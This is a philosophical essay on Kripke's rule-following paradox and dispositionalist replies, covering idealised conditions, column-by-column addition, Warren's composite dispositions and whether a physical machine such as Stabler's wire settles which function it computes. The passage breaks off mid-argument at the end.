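Kripke considers this reply. Suppose surgeons stuff the woman's brain with enough extra matter to hold enormous numbers, and "some magic elixir" keeps her alive while she adds them. His first answer is that nobody has any idea what she would say. She might go insane, or she might start to follow a quus-like rule.

Boghossian thinks this proves less than Kripke wanted. If nobody knows what an enlarged brain would do, nobody is entitled to assert that the woman would give the sum, but it may still be true that she would. Our ignorance doesn't rule out that scientists might one day find a physical description of the right conditions.

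His second answer does more damage. When people say that she would give the sum "other things being equal", he thinks they aren't really making a prediction about brain surgery. They are imagining that she somehow gets the means to carry out her intentions for very long numbers, and that she then carries them out. Naturally she gives the sum, because they have assumed that she intends to add. The circle goes like this:

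1. According to the account, she means addition because she would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions.
2. Surgeons could enlarge her brain in many different ways. After some operations, she might give the sum of two four-billion-digit numbers. After others, she might say 5, or scream.
3. The account therefore has to say which operations count as ideal.
4. It is tempting to exclude an operation that leaves her saying 5, on the grounds that it stops her from doing what she means to do.
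5. But that depends on what she means. If she means skaddition, which gives 5 once a number has more than three billion digits, this operation is the successful one.
6. So the account needs a fact about whether she means addition or skaddition in order to pick out the ideal conditions, and that is the fact it set out to explain.

Kripke accepts that she would give the sum if she meant addition and could carry out her intentions. But she would also say 5 if she meant skaddition and could carry out her intentions. We can't use either fact to determine which function she means, because we would already need to know that to work out which answer she would give.

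The dispositionalist can avoid the circle by describing the operation in purely anatomical terms, without mentioning intentions. But then Kripke's first answer applies again, since nobody knows what the person would say after the operation.

### Is a long sum like an ideal gas?

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, thought Kripke's first answer set an unreasonable standard. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), he held that people with unbounded memory could, other things being equal, add any two numbers, and that we can say this without knowing what else would happen to them. Kowalenko's *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (2008) sets out the comparison with physics that Fodor relied on.

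The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. It holds exactly only if the molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, which would require a world without electrical forces. Physicists accept the law even though they can't say much about what such a world would be like. Boghossian endorsed Fodor's reply in his 1989 survey and applied it to the horses on Alpha Centauri. We can know that a traveller who survived the trip would call them "horse" without knowing everything else about a person who could survive it.

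Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke, replied in 2005 that the two cases differ in three ways. The gas law belongs to an established theory of molecules in motion, real gases roughly follow it, and physicists can make it more accurate by adding what it leaves out. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre flask at 0 °C, the ideal law predicts a pressure of about 22.4 atmospheres. Van der Waals' equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and attraction, gives about 19.8, which is closer to what one would measure. Kusch argues that the claim about unbounded memory belongs to no established science, that no experiment comes anywhere near the numbers involved, and that it isn't clear how one would correct the claim by putting the limits back.

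Kowalenko doesn't think that a good idealisation has to meet these conditions. Scientists may discover a new law before they have the theory it belongs to. And adding back what a law leaves out doesn't always improve its predictions gradually. He borrows an example from Ronald Laymon in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine each have size 1 and alternate in direction, and the last has size 2. A scientist who discovers them one at a time will calculate a total of 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on, without getting any closer to the truth. She gets the right total only when she adds the hundredth force, which makes it 3 or −1 depending on its direction.

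Kowalenko thinks that some idealisations are useful because they separate parts of a system that always operate together. Psychologists have evidence that working memory, the short-term store that people use while calculating, is separate from their understanding of arithmetic. In one study he cites, older subjects answered arithmetic problems faster than younger ones but no more accurately. He infers that the younger ones had less efficient memories, not a poorer grasp of arithmetic. In other experiments, young adults got about 1% of single-digit additions wrong, 18% of small problems of the form x + y − z, and 28% of such problems with two-digit numbers. He thinks that people keep trying to find the right answer as problems get harder, but that their memory fails more often. He finds it contrived to suppose that they are instead successfully computing some more complicated function.

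This is a good reason not to treat ordinary mistakes as correct answers to a different question. It doesn't help much against skaddition, because someone trying to add and someone trying to skadd should make the same mistakes on any problem a psychologist could set. Kowalenko also says that addition is the simpler hypothesis, but Kripke had already denied that simplicity determines what a speaker means.

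The gas and the woman also differ in a more basic way. Physicists can describe an ideal gas without mentioning the ideal gas law. They treat the molecules as points that don't attract each other, apply Newton's mechanics to their collisions with the walls, and take temperature to measure their average energy of motion. PV = nRT then follows. We can also describe unlimited memory without mentioning addition, but nobody has a theory that implies a person with unlimited memory would give the sum. It does follow if we add that she means addition, but then the account is circular, as Kripke objected. Fodor's comparison therefore answers the complaint about ignorance better than the charge of circularity.

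### Engines and speed limiters

Even if we knew what the woman would say after the operation, we might learn nothing from her answer about her as she is now. Boghossian made this point in 1989 with the example of a tortoise that would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster. Nobody would say on that basis that the tortoise can overtake hares. Only some idealisations are fair, and Boghossian had no general account of which ones. At the time, he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the dispositionalist's idealisation was unfair.

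By 2015 Boghossian was prepared to argue that it is unfair to appeal to what someone would say with far greater mental powers. A Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley when both are at top speed. It might if it were as powerful as a Ferrari, but that doesn't show what the Golf is disposed to do. In the same way, Boghossian argues, we can ask what the woman would say if she were sober, rested and somewhere quiet, because these changes to her circumstances leave her mental powers roughly as they are. Giving her far greater powers would mean describing someone else's dispositions, when the question was how she manages to mean addition with the brain she has.

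Kowalenko prefers a different car example, which he takes from Alexander Bird. Someone fits a speed limiter to a powerful car, so that it never goes faster than a car with a weak engine. If we imagine the powerful car without the limiter, we learn something about the engine it already has. Kowalenko thinks the woman's short-term memory is a limiter of this kind.

Much then depends on whether her memory is part of the engine. Pencil and paper give Kowalenko some support because they let her add far longer numbers without changing anything in her head, and this is a change in her circumstances by Boghossian's own test. But paper can't extend her life to four centuries. Also, a mechanic can measure the engine's power on a test bench, but nobody can test whether the woman's "engine" is one for addition or for skaddition, since the two differ only on sums she will never reach.

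Another way to defend her disposition is to say that death merely hides it. A fragile glass is still fragile if good packing keeps it from breaking when it falls, or if a sorcerer is waiting to make it unbreakable the moment it drops. C. B. Martin and John Heil argue along these lines that the woman can be disposed to add enormous numbers even if she would never manage it. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird object that the packing and the sorcerer are outside the glass, whereas the limits that stop the woman belong to her own mind, and Boghossian agrees with them.

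### Magpies and the Pope

The conditions also have to prevent mistakes. Kripke imagined someone who regularly forgets to carry when he is well rested and in a pleasant room, which are supposedly ideal conditions. Boghossian adds that what is ideal for one creature may not be ideal for another. Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug from *Star Wars*, might add best in a noisy room with harsh lighting and no sleep. If meaning addition consisted of being disposed to give the sum when rested and undisturbed, Jabba couldn't mean addition.

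Boghossian made a more general argument in 1989. The dispositionalist needs conditions that make mistakes impossible, and has to describe them without mentioning beliefs or meanings, because those are what the account is trying to explain. Boghossian thinks nobody can describe such conditions without mentioning them.

His example is a man called Neil who sees a currawong, an Australian bird that resembles a magpie, and thinks it is a magpie. Neil may believe that this is what magpies look like, or that there are no other birds in the area. He may believe that the Pope is always right and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Indefinitely many combinations of beliefs could lead him to the same mistake.

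The same problem arises in arithmetic. The woman might answer 126 to 68 + 57 because a calculator she trusts displays 126, or because she thinks the questioner wants every answer raised by one. Ideal conditions would have to exclude all such beliefs, and a list of them would never end. Each item would also be a belief *about* something, so the list would presuppose what the account has to explain. Someone could try to describe the brain states that constitute these beliefs instead, but to identify them he would already need a theory of what makes a brain state a belief about calculators and not about something else. The conditions can't exclude all beliefs either, because a person without any wouldn't recognise that someone had asked her a question.

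Alexander Miller treats this as two problems, one about circularity and one about infinity. (The infinity here is in the beliefs that could interfere, so the problem arises even for 2 + 2. It isn't the infinity objection, which is about sums too long to answer.) He thinks that a very sophisticated dispositionalist could solve the first by borrowing a method from David Lewis, who defined mental states together by their causes and effects. One writes down a theory of the states in question and replaces each state's name with a variable:

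T(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ) becomes: there are states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose a theory contains only one belief, the belief that the calculator is right. Seeing the display causes this belief, and the belief and the question "68 + 57" together cause the woman to say 126. The definition is then that there is a state x which seeing the display causes, and which together with the question causes her to say 126. This definition doesn't use the word "belief", and the dispositionalist can require x to be absent without saying what x is about.

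However, a realistic theory would need to include every combination of beliefs that might interfere, and these combinations seem endless. Miller therefore concludes that the infinity problem defeats even the sophisticated account.

Denis McManus replies that many familiar explanations have the same feature. We say that a match lit because someone struck it, though damp, wind, a lack of oxygen or any number of other things could have prevented it. Nobody could finish this list, but we don't take that as a reason to stop explaining fires by struck matches. McManus thinks that we don't properly understand explanation by dispositions in general, and that it is a mistake to treat the difficulty as peculiar to meaning.

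McManus seems right that an endless list of exceptions isn't fatal by itself. But chemists don't need the list, because they can say that whatever stops a match from lighting keeps the fuel from getting hot enough or from reacting with oxygen. The obvious common feature of the beliefs that interfere with "magpie" is that they lead Neil to apply the word to birds that aren't magpies, and this only counts as interference if "magpie" means magpie. So McManus's reply makes the infinity look less serious, but a dispositionalist who wants to replace the list with a general description still has to avoid this circularity.

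### Conditions without a list of exceptions

Some philosophers try to do without the list. In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve says dispositionalists usually face a choice between excluding each exception by name, which makes the account impossibly long, and saying "in normal circumstances", which risks making it trivial. He thinks this choice looks unavoidable only because philosophers exaggerate how many kinds of exception there are.

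Båve rejects Kripke's version of the account for "+" because he thinks the problems of mistakes and finitude refute it. That version asks too much of speakers. Nobody would say that understanding "prime" requires a disposition to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. More plausibly, a person who understands a word is disposed to accept something obvious that serves to define it. For "+", he suggests an inference about counting: if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing belongs to both kinds, then there are m + n things in total.

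He works out the details for the simpler concept *and*. A person possesses it if she has some concept that meets three conditions for any two propositions p and q. The first is that if she considered inferring p from "p and q" for a suitable amount of time, and had no motivating reason against doing so, she would immediately infer it. The same must hold for inferring q from "p and q", and for inferring "p and q" from p and q together. These conditions only have to hold sufficiently often, so an occasional misfiring neuron doesn't matter.

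The phrase "no motivating reason against" covers all the interfering beliefs at once, so the definition doesn't need an endless list of them. But having a reason is a mental state with content. Båve points out that his definition of the concept *and* isn't circular, since that concept doesn't appear in it. That is enough to explain one concept using others, but it wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who asks what gives any thought its content.

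Long cases are also a problem here, because the definition covers every pair of propositions, including some that would take centuries to read. A sceptic could invent a concept that works like *and* for propositions short enough to consider and differently for longer ones. To rule it out, we would have to know what the woman would infer if she could consider the longer ones, which is again a question about what she would do with an enlarged brain.

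Jared Warren keeps "normal" conditions and tries to define them. Reiland reports that Warren counts a situation as normal when nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with the working of her mind. The responses that count are those she would give in the overwhelming majority of these situations and would give again after checking. Warren deals with long sums separately, by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object that this account doesn't determine whether a speaker is right when she says "table" in front of a table at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. She is wrong if she means tabair (a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, or a table anywhere else), and they doubt that anyone can specify normal conditions that exclude this possibility without relying on what she means.

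### If she had every answer

Guardo (2021) observes that the debate has mostly concerned a few challenges that Kripke raised, and adds another, which he calls the privilege problem. It would remain even if someone solved the problem of finitude. According to Reiland's summary, the dispositionalist says that the dispositions that don't lead to mistakes determine what the speaker means. The dispositionalist then has to explain why those dispositions count, and not the larger set that includes dispositions to make mistakes. The reason can't be that they match the rule, even if they match it perfectly, because the dispositions are supposed to explain which rule it is.

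Boghossian raises a similar difficulty about long sums. Even if the woman is disposed to give the sum under wildly improved conditions, she is also disposed to die before answering. A dispositionalist needs a reason for saying that the first disposition matters to what she means and the second doesn't.

Guardo also argues that the infinity of cases was never central to Kripke's puzzle. Even if everyone had, impossibly, already answered every addition problem correctly, the sceptic could still suggest that "+" stands for a function that gave the sum in the past but now always gives 5. All those answers, and the dispositions that produced them, fit his suggestion. He made the same kind of suggestion with clock addition and the year 3000, and infinitely many answers don't rule it out. The dispositionalist could reply that the woman is already disposed to answer 125 on her fiftieth birthday,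 as well as today. But Guardo doubts that ordinary dispositions are tied to particular dates. If hers were, he thinks, they would have to represent the date, and the sceptic could then ask what makes them about that date rather than another.

This last step may not follow. A fragile glass would break if it fell next Tuesday, assuming nobody had altered it by then, even though nothing in the glass represents Tuesday. Perhaps the woman's disposition likewise covers her fiftieth birthday without representing it. But she might have changed by then. If she says 5, the dispositionalist has to be able to say whether she has made a mistake or begun to mean something else, and giving her more memory wouldn't help with that.

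### What a fair idealisation would need

A description of ideal conditions avoids Kripke's circle only if someone can tell whether the conditions hold without already knowing what the woman means. "Unlimited paper, and enough years to fill it" meets this requirement, but "free from anything that would make her answer wrongly" doesn't. "Working normally" meets it only if there is an independent standard of normality. Biologists might say that a brain works normally when it does what it evolved to do, but Boghossian doubts that evolution could have favoured one way over another of treating numbers that no human could reach.

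The description also has to rule out changes to whatever the dispositionalist thinks matters about her, so that the surgeons don't install a new rule along with the new memory, and it has to settle her answer. If one operation that fits the description would lead her to say the sum and another would lead her to say 5, the description doesn't favour addition. The dispositionalist can't discard the second operation just because 5 is the wrong answer.

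Physicists have a theory of what the gas molecules would do, and they can get it without assuming the law. A dispositionalist would need a comparable theory of what the woman would do. It might begin with how she works each column of a sum, because she already does that and an extra million sheets of paper needn't change how she does it.

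## Can a few steps, repeated, cover every case?

A child learns to add by learning the sums of single digits and a routine for applying them to longer numbers. The routine is the same for numbers with two digits as for numbers with two hundred. If the woman's dispositions about "+" are dispositions to carry out this routine, she may not need a separate disposition for each sum, and it might not matter that she would die before finishing the longest ones.

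### Two hundred cases

To add a column, she needs to know the upper digit, the lower digit and whether she carried a 1 from the column to the right. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the digits are a and b and the carry is c, she finds a + b + c, writes down its last digit, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. She never carries more than 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

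She must also be disposed to start on the right with nothing carried, to move one column to the left after each step, to treat a blank as 0, and to stop when she has no digits left and nothing to carry. For 68 + 57, she proceeds like this:

1. 8 + 7 = 15. She writes 5 and carries 1.
2. 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. She writes 2 and carries 1.
3. The next column is blank, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. She writes 1 and carries nothing.
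4. She has no more digits and no carry, so she stops. The answer is 125.

Her past sums, which all involved numbers below 57, can't have included all 200 cases. In the right-hand column, she could have met any of the 100 cases without a carry. But she has only carried a 1 into columns where both digits were 5 or less, which adds at most 36 more. So 6 + 5 with a carry is new to her, and a sceptic who looks only at her past could claim that she has an odd rule for it. Her dispositions rule this out, because she would answer any of the 200 cases if asked. At ten seconds each, she could answer all of them in about half an hour.

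### Blackburn, Tennant and Warren

Simon Blackburn proposed a version of this reply in 1984. Podlaskowski quotes his view that "+" stands for the function that accords with a speaker's "extended dispositions". These include the answers she would give and keep after investigation. They also include any answer she would accept if she repeated her usual procedures often enough, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often.

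Neil Tennant, who credits the idea to Jon Cogburn, argued in 1997 that it is "too extravagant a demand" to expect a speaker to carry out every addition. Instead, he would show her any part of a calculation and ask whether it is correct. Podlaskowski's example is a fragment from the middle of a long sum, with 67 above 15 and 82 underneath. She can confirm that the fragment is correct without seeing the rest of the sum, as long as she knows nothing was carried in from the right.

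Blackburn's version still depends on what a speaker would accept after more repetitions than she could live through, so Kripke can ask how anyone knows what that would be, as he did about the enlarged brain. Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) instead builds the disposition for a long sum out of dispositions she already has. Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021) explains that Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. A speaker has a *simple* disposition to answer 4 to 2 + 2 straight away. She has a *complex* disposition to answer 3,997 to 1,091 + 2,906, since she would get there by working through the columns. For a sum she could never finish, she has only a *composite* disposition, which means that the answer is what certain linked dispositions of hers would together produce.

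Guardo imagines someone who adds so slowly that he would die before reaching the fourteenth step of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. That step is 1 + 3, and he is already disposed to answer 4 when asked for 1 + 3. On Warren's view, he has the composite disposition because he has a disposition like this for every column.

Warren's account doesn't need an imagined surgeon or elixir, which is an advantage. But a speaker can have a composite disposition to give an answer that they would never give. Reiland reports Boghossian's objection that our finite cognitive powers limit our dispositions to respond. Warren could accept that limit for responses to whole sums and reply that the relevant dispositions are those for the individual steps.

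Guardo finds this part of Warren's theory promising. In a later paper, *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (2023), he lists Blackburn, Tomoji Shogenji, Martin and Heil, and Warren as defenders of the view that a speaker's dispositions cover the whole of addition. But he considers the dispute a distraction, since he doesn't think Kripke's puzzle depends on infinity.

### Picking up where she left off

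*Dispositions, Rule-Following, and Infinity* offers a proof that someone who has learned to add is disposed to answer every sum. It assumes only that her life goes on for long enough, since her brain can already work through one column after another. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. On the first day, she works on the sum by her usual method.
2. If she has used her method up to the end of one day and hasn't finished, she picks up where she left off the next day and uses the same method.
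3. So she uses the same method every day until she finishes.
4. The sum has finitely many columns, so she does finish, and her answer is the sum.

The argument uses mathematical induction. If something is true of the first day, and whenever it is true of one day it is also true of the next, then it is true of every day. The paper supports premise 2 by pointing out that we often use a dead person's techniques to judge how they would have completed a project. According to the paper, there is no reason to suppose that the woman would change her technique on any particular day.

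That isn't enough to establish premise 2, which has to hold for every day. At one column per second for sixteen hours a day, three billion columns take about 52,000 days, and other sums take far longer. If she has a one in a million chance each day of changing her technique, nobody would expect her to change it tomorrow, but her chance of going a million days without changing it is only about 37%. Similarly, having no reason to expect any particular lottery ticket to win doesn't show that none will.

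Premise 2 also rests on an assumption about what her method is. If her method were to stop for good at the four-billionth column, she could pick up where she left off each morning just as faithfully, but her answers to the longest sums would be different.

### An adder who stops

A man could learn the same 200 cases and work from right to left, but always stop after a fixed number of columns. If he stops after two, then for 68 + 57 he writes the 5, carries 1, writes the 2, and gives 25 as his answer. He takes the same first two steps as the woman but never takes the third.

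Someone who stops after k columns gives the last k digits of the sum, or in other words the remainder when the sum is divided by 10^k. He is in effect adding hours on a clock with 10^k hours on its dial. If k is four billion, he and the woman will agree on every sum that either of them could live to finish. (To compute skaddition instead, he would rub everything out and write 5 on finding that a number had more than three billion digits.)

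The 200 cases alone therefore don't determine which function she computes. The function also depends on her disposition to move to the next column, and the sceptic will ask why this is a disposition to keep moving indefinitely rather than to stop at column four billion. Wittgenstein's pupil raised the same difficulty when he insisted that he had gone on in the same way.

The best answer is that her steps don't depend on which column she is in. She writes 5 and carries 1 because she sees an 8 above a 7 and has no carry. To stop on schedule, the man needs to keep a count that eventually reaches ten digits, or rely on some other cue. She does neither, and we can establish this today without knowing what she means by "+".

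We could test this by giving each of them a sheet labelled "columns 5,000,000,001 to 5,000,003,000", with the incoming carry marked. She would fill it in as usual, and the man would hand it back blank. The sceptic might move the stopping point to a column whose number is too long for any label, but she would also fill in an unlabelled sheet without asking which columns it came from.

In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman relies on the same kind of indifference. If he had to add 1 to a number ending in 7, he would change the 7 to an 8 and ignore the digits to its left, even if there were more of them than he could ever read. If he saw two such numbers with 5 given as their sum, he would know that the answer was wrong. A sceptic could reinterpret the sentence "it doesn't matter what is to the left of the 7" so that it covers only shorter numbers. Jackman replies that he is relying on the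 fact that he ignores those digits, not on a sentence about them.

Jackman admits that this doesn't rule out every rival. A function might get a single digit of an enormous sum wrong, and nobody would notice at a glance. Tennant's test helps here because a wrong answer must come from at least one wrong step, and the woman would reject that step if someone showed her the relevant part of the page. We can therefore identify addition as the function whose worked answers, however long, contain no step that she would reject. She would only have to look at one small fragment, so she wouldn't need to live long enough to check the whole calculation.

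A column's position makes no difference to how she works it, just as the date makes no difference to how a glass breaks. This is the reply to a sceptic who says that her responses fit another description equally well, namely that she works columns in this way provided that they come before column four billion.

The condition of her body does depend on how long she has been working, though, because she tires and ages. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, point out that her adding and her decay together fit a deviant rule, which is to give the sum of small and moderately large numbers and "otherwise get sick and die". Someone who describes only how she works a column needs a reason for leaving out her decay.

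### Keeping one's place

Podlaskowski objects that Tennant and others with similar proposals underestimate what it takes to combine the steps. An adder has to work through the columns in the right order, and people can do this only for a limited time. He imagines someone with wandering attention and almost no working memory, who can add any single column but is "arithmetically adrift" when faced with ten. He thinks we would all be in the same position given enough columns.

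Writing on paper removes much of this difficulty. If the woman writes each carry above the next column, she can find her place by looking for the first column with no digit underneath. She can then see everything she needs for the next step, even if she has forgotten all the previous ones. Podlaskowski's adder could do the same. Keeping track of the carry takes only one mark at each step, even when the numbers have a billion digits.

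Podlaskowski also doubts that using every word can be broken into small enough steps. Someone who understands "and" can infer p from "p and q", but if p is too long to read in a lifetime, she seems unable to make even part of the inference. She could perhaps copy p one letter at a time, but she would need a routine for finding where p ends, and most people who understand "and" have never learned one.

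His solution is to describe a speaker without mentioning her memory or attention span. He distinguishes this kind of abstraction from idealisation. A physicist *idealises* a pendulum by treating its bob as if it had no size, and *abstracts* from its temperature by leaving temperature out of the description. Kripke's circle arose because there are many ways to enlarge a memory, and abstraction avoids it because there is only one way to leave memory out. In work with Nicholaos Jones, Podlaskowski argues that the speaker's dispositions in this abstract description determine what she means.

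We still have to decide which factors to leave out. Podlaskowski expects scientists to separate the traits that make someone competent with a word from those that only affect her performance, and he cites Kowalenko's evidence that memory is distinct from the understanding of arithmetic. He acknowledges that the separation might fail if the brain were simply a neural network, because the same connections would then underlie both. The comparison with the pendulum is also imperfect. Physicists can ignore a pendulum's temperature because it hardly affects the swing, but attention greatly affects people's answers to long sums. Podlaskowski can call attention irrelevant to what someone means by "+" only if he has already decided that her steps matter more than her final answers.

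### Ten thousand columns

The steps have so far been free of mistakes. Now suppose that the woman makes one slip per 10,000 columns, which makes her ten times as careful as in the earlier example. If slips are again independent, she has a 0.9999^n chance of getting a sum with n columns right:

| Columns | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
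| 1,000,000 | about 4 in 10^44 |

She would live long enough to finish a million columns, which would take her less than three weeks. But even though she is 99.99% reliable in each column, her final answer would almost certainly be wrong. So she means addition if her steps determine what she means, but not if her final answers do.

It is hard to say what else she would mean. If she worked the same million-column sum a thousand times, she would probably give a thousand different wrong answers. The correct answer would still be more likely than any other, because in each column she is far more likely to write the right digit than any particular wrong digit. A dispositionalist could say she means the function that gives her most probable answer to each sum. But it would be odd to call her disposed to give an answer she has a 4 in 10^44 chance of giving. Real slips can also be systematic. Handfield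 and Bird discuss a man who answers 456 to 189 + 277 because he forgets to carry from the right-hand column. If his memory is poor enough, 456 may be his most probable answer.

Checking each column helps her much more than checking the total. If she works the whole million-column sum three times, hoping to get the same total twice, she will almost certainly get three different totals. If she instead works each column three times before moving on, and takes the result that comes up at least twice, she will get only about three columns in a hundred million wrong. Her chance of getting the whole sum right rises to 97%.

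No fixed number of checks is enough for every sum. With three billion columns, she would have to work each one five times to get back to 97%, which would take about 475 years without sleep. Podlaskowski also quotes Martin Kusch's objection to Blackburn that repeating a calculation needn't make the result more reliable, and might make it less so. The 97% figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a tired woman may well make the same mistake three times.

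The woman's answers to single columns pass Warren's test for mistakes, since she would give them in almost all normal situations and again after checking. But she has no answer to a million-column sum that would pass, so Warren has to apply the test to each step before combining the steps.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, doubts that checking can pick out the right function even for short sums. As he states Warren's condition, the share of other answers must approach zero as the speaker makes more attempts. But a rule could require quaddition on every prime-numbered attempt and addition on the rest. Someone who always gives the sum would break this rule on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger (16.8% of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, but less than 8% of the first million), so the share of her answers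 that break the rule also approaches zero. Warren could reply that she doesn't number her attempts, just as she doesn't number her columns. That reply would rely on how she works, not only on how often she gives each answer.

### Why the steps should count for more

A dispositionalist can't justify giving the steps priority by saying that they lead to the sum, since this would assume that the speaker means addition. Handfield and Bird call the need for an independent reason the "privileging problem". They argue that anyone who says a pocket calculator's processor contains the rule for addition, and that its small display and memory just limit what it can do, must explain why the processor determines the rule, rather than the processor and memory together. They don't think the problem is insoluble, and they suggest that a solution might come from neuropsychology or evolution. In 2007, however,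 they knew of no defender of dispositions who had started working on it.

One possible reason is that the steps explain the totals. The man answered 456 because he wrote 6 for 9 + 7, wrote 5 for 8 + 7, and then carried 1 to get 4. His total doesn't explain how he worked the columns. But forgetting to carry from the first column is also part of the explanation, so we can't identify his mistakes from the explanation alone.

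Looking at what people correct is more promising. If the woman finds that a total doesn't match her columns, she checks the columns and changes the total. She doesn't decide that 9 + 7 must be 15 to keep her first total. We can see this from what she crosses out, without knowing what she means. It also fits Jackman's view that no group of dispositions determines meaning by itself, and that a disposition is mistaken when it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. He might call a raccoon a "cat" in poor light, but this is a mistake because he would call it a "raccoon" up close.

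This approach also handles people whose steps are wrong. Someone who has misremembered 8 + 7 as 14 will answer 124 to 68 + 57 every time, even if she reworks the columns. If her steps were always the final standard, 124 would be the correct answer given what she means by "+". But if she puts eight coins beside seven and counts fifteen, she will change how she adds that column. The steps take priority over the totals because she uses them to correct the totals, and counting takes priority over the steps for the same reason.

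Guardo would ask why her corrections should matter more than her other dispositions, such as her disposition to leave a mistake alone when she is tired. The dispositionalist could reply that following a rule involves holding oneself to a standard, and that people show what that standard is when they correct their own work. This seems plausible for people, but it doesn't apply to a pocket calculator, which never corrects its own work.

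## Does a computer or a trained network settle which function it computes?

A pocket calculator can't correct its own work, but engineers can find out exactly how it works, which nobody can yet do for a person. A dispositionalist might therefore hope that machines are the easy case. If a calculator's circuits settle that it adds, perhaps something in the woman's brain settles that she does, and a trained network's weights might settle which function it computes. Kripke rejected the comparison with machines in his 1982 book.

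### The program and the machine

Someone might use "machine" to mean a program, a set of instructions one could write on paper. A program for addition covers every sum, but the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions, just as he reinterpreted the ones the woman had in mind.

If "machine" means a physical object, it runs without anyone interpreting it. Kripke objects that it accepts only finitely many numbers, and that any number of different programs give the same outputs for those. It can also break. When a wire melts or a gear slips, the display may show a wrong answer. We can call this a malfunction only by appealing to the program that the designer meant the machine to run, and a different designer might have wanted the wire to melt. In the comments on Edward Feser's blog post *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a reader points out that people design fuses to melt.

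Kripke returned to the subject in lectures in 1984, speaking for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lectures from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of software that could run on different kinds of hardware. According to Burgess, the crucial point is that "x is malfunctioning" doesn't express a physical property. "x is malfunctioning *as an implementation of program T*" arguably does, but someone has to choose T.

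Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous number N, and 0 otherwise. A machine that showed 0 for every larger number would be faulty if it was meant to multiply, but not if it was meant to nultiply. As Kripke put it, the computers we deal with didn't "just fall from the sky". People built them, and we know roughly what those people wanted, so we rarely notice that we have chosen a program.

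Many circuits in ordinary computers add numbers using 32 binary digits, which can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a program adds 1 to the largest of these, the circuit gives 0. The same result from the same circuit would be a serious error in a bank's accounts but is correct in SHA-256, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, which relies on sums starting again from 0 when they pass the maximum.

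Kripke's claim that a machine accepts only finitely many numbers is true of a calculator with an eight-place display, but a finite machine need not have a longest input. Burgess reports that Kripke devoted much of his lecture to finite automata, which are machines with limited storage, and explained how they can add and why they can't multiply. An adding machine that receives one column of digits at a time, starting from the right, needs only two internal states, one for carrying 1 and one for carrying nothing. It could work through a billion columns without more memory. A multiplying machine has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so it must store the digits it has received, and a long enough number will exceed any fixed amount of storage.

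The column-by-column adder's size doesn't limit the sums it can do. But it will eventually wear out, so what it would do with the longest sums depends on what we count as wearing out.

### Stabler's wire

The computer scientist Edward Stabler thought that a small addition to the usual account of computing would answer Kripke. His *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) claims to do this without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes his definition. In slightly simpler words, a physical system computes a function f if and only if:

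1. there is a scheme that matches the system's input states with the numbers f applies to, and its output states with the values of f; and
2. physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances, if the system went through the states for some input and operated normally *for long enough*, it would go through the states for f's value.

The words "for long enough" allow for long sums. The machine doesn't have to last until it finishes one, provided it would give the right output if it did.

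Stabler illustrates this with a wire, which is a good test because there is very little inside it to argue about. When a number of electrical pulses go in at one end, the same number come out at the other. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if someone sends more. He then introduces a rival function called quidentity. With the boundary moved slightly to fit the wire, it is:

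quid(n) = n, if n is at most 10

quid(n) = 0, otherwise

If someone carried the wire, undamaged, to a planet where people use quidentity as we use identity, the people there would call it an excellent quidentity device, even though we would call it a very limited or faulty identity device. Ramos-Díaz argues that no physical fact about the wire makes either description wrong.

Stabler would reply that the wire would pass on eleven pulses if it were operating normally. But the philosopher Jeff Buechner, who also worked from Kripke's lectures, argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) that we can idealise a machine's behaviour only if we already know which function it computes. If the wire is a quidentity device, it is operating normally when it stops at ten, and passing on eleven pulses would be a fault. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard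 View* (2018), Buechner argues that the problem threatens the ordinary definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing computations.

Stabler's side has a good answer to the charge of circularity. An engineer can describe the conditions in purely physical terms, such as the copper being intact and below a certain temperature, without mentioning the identity function. She can also find out why the wire stops. Each pulse may heat it a little, so that it would carry more pulses if someone cooled it, or it may have a counter attached that cuts the connection after ten. These are physically different devices, and she can tell them apart without asking what anyone wanted them for. The physical difference is the same kind of evidence as the woman's indifference to which column she is adding.

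Ramos-Díaz can accept all of this. The engineer has explained why the wire stops, but she hasn't shown that it should have kept going. Someone who wanted a cut-off at ten might have chosen a thin wire because it overheats. The physical facts can refute the claim that the wire contains a counter, but they don't determine whether stopping at ten is a failure or a success.

His own conclusion is much stronger, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

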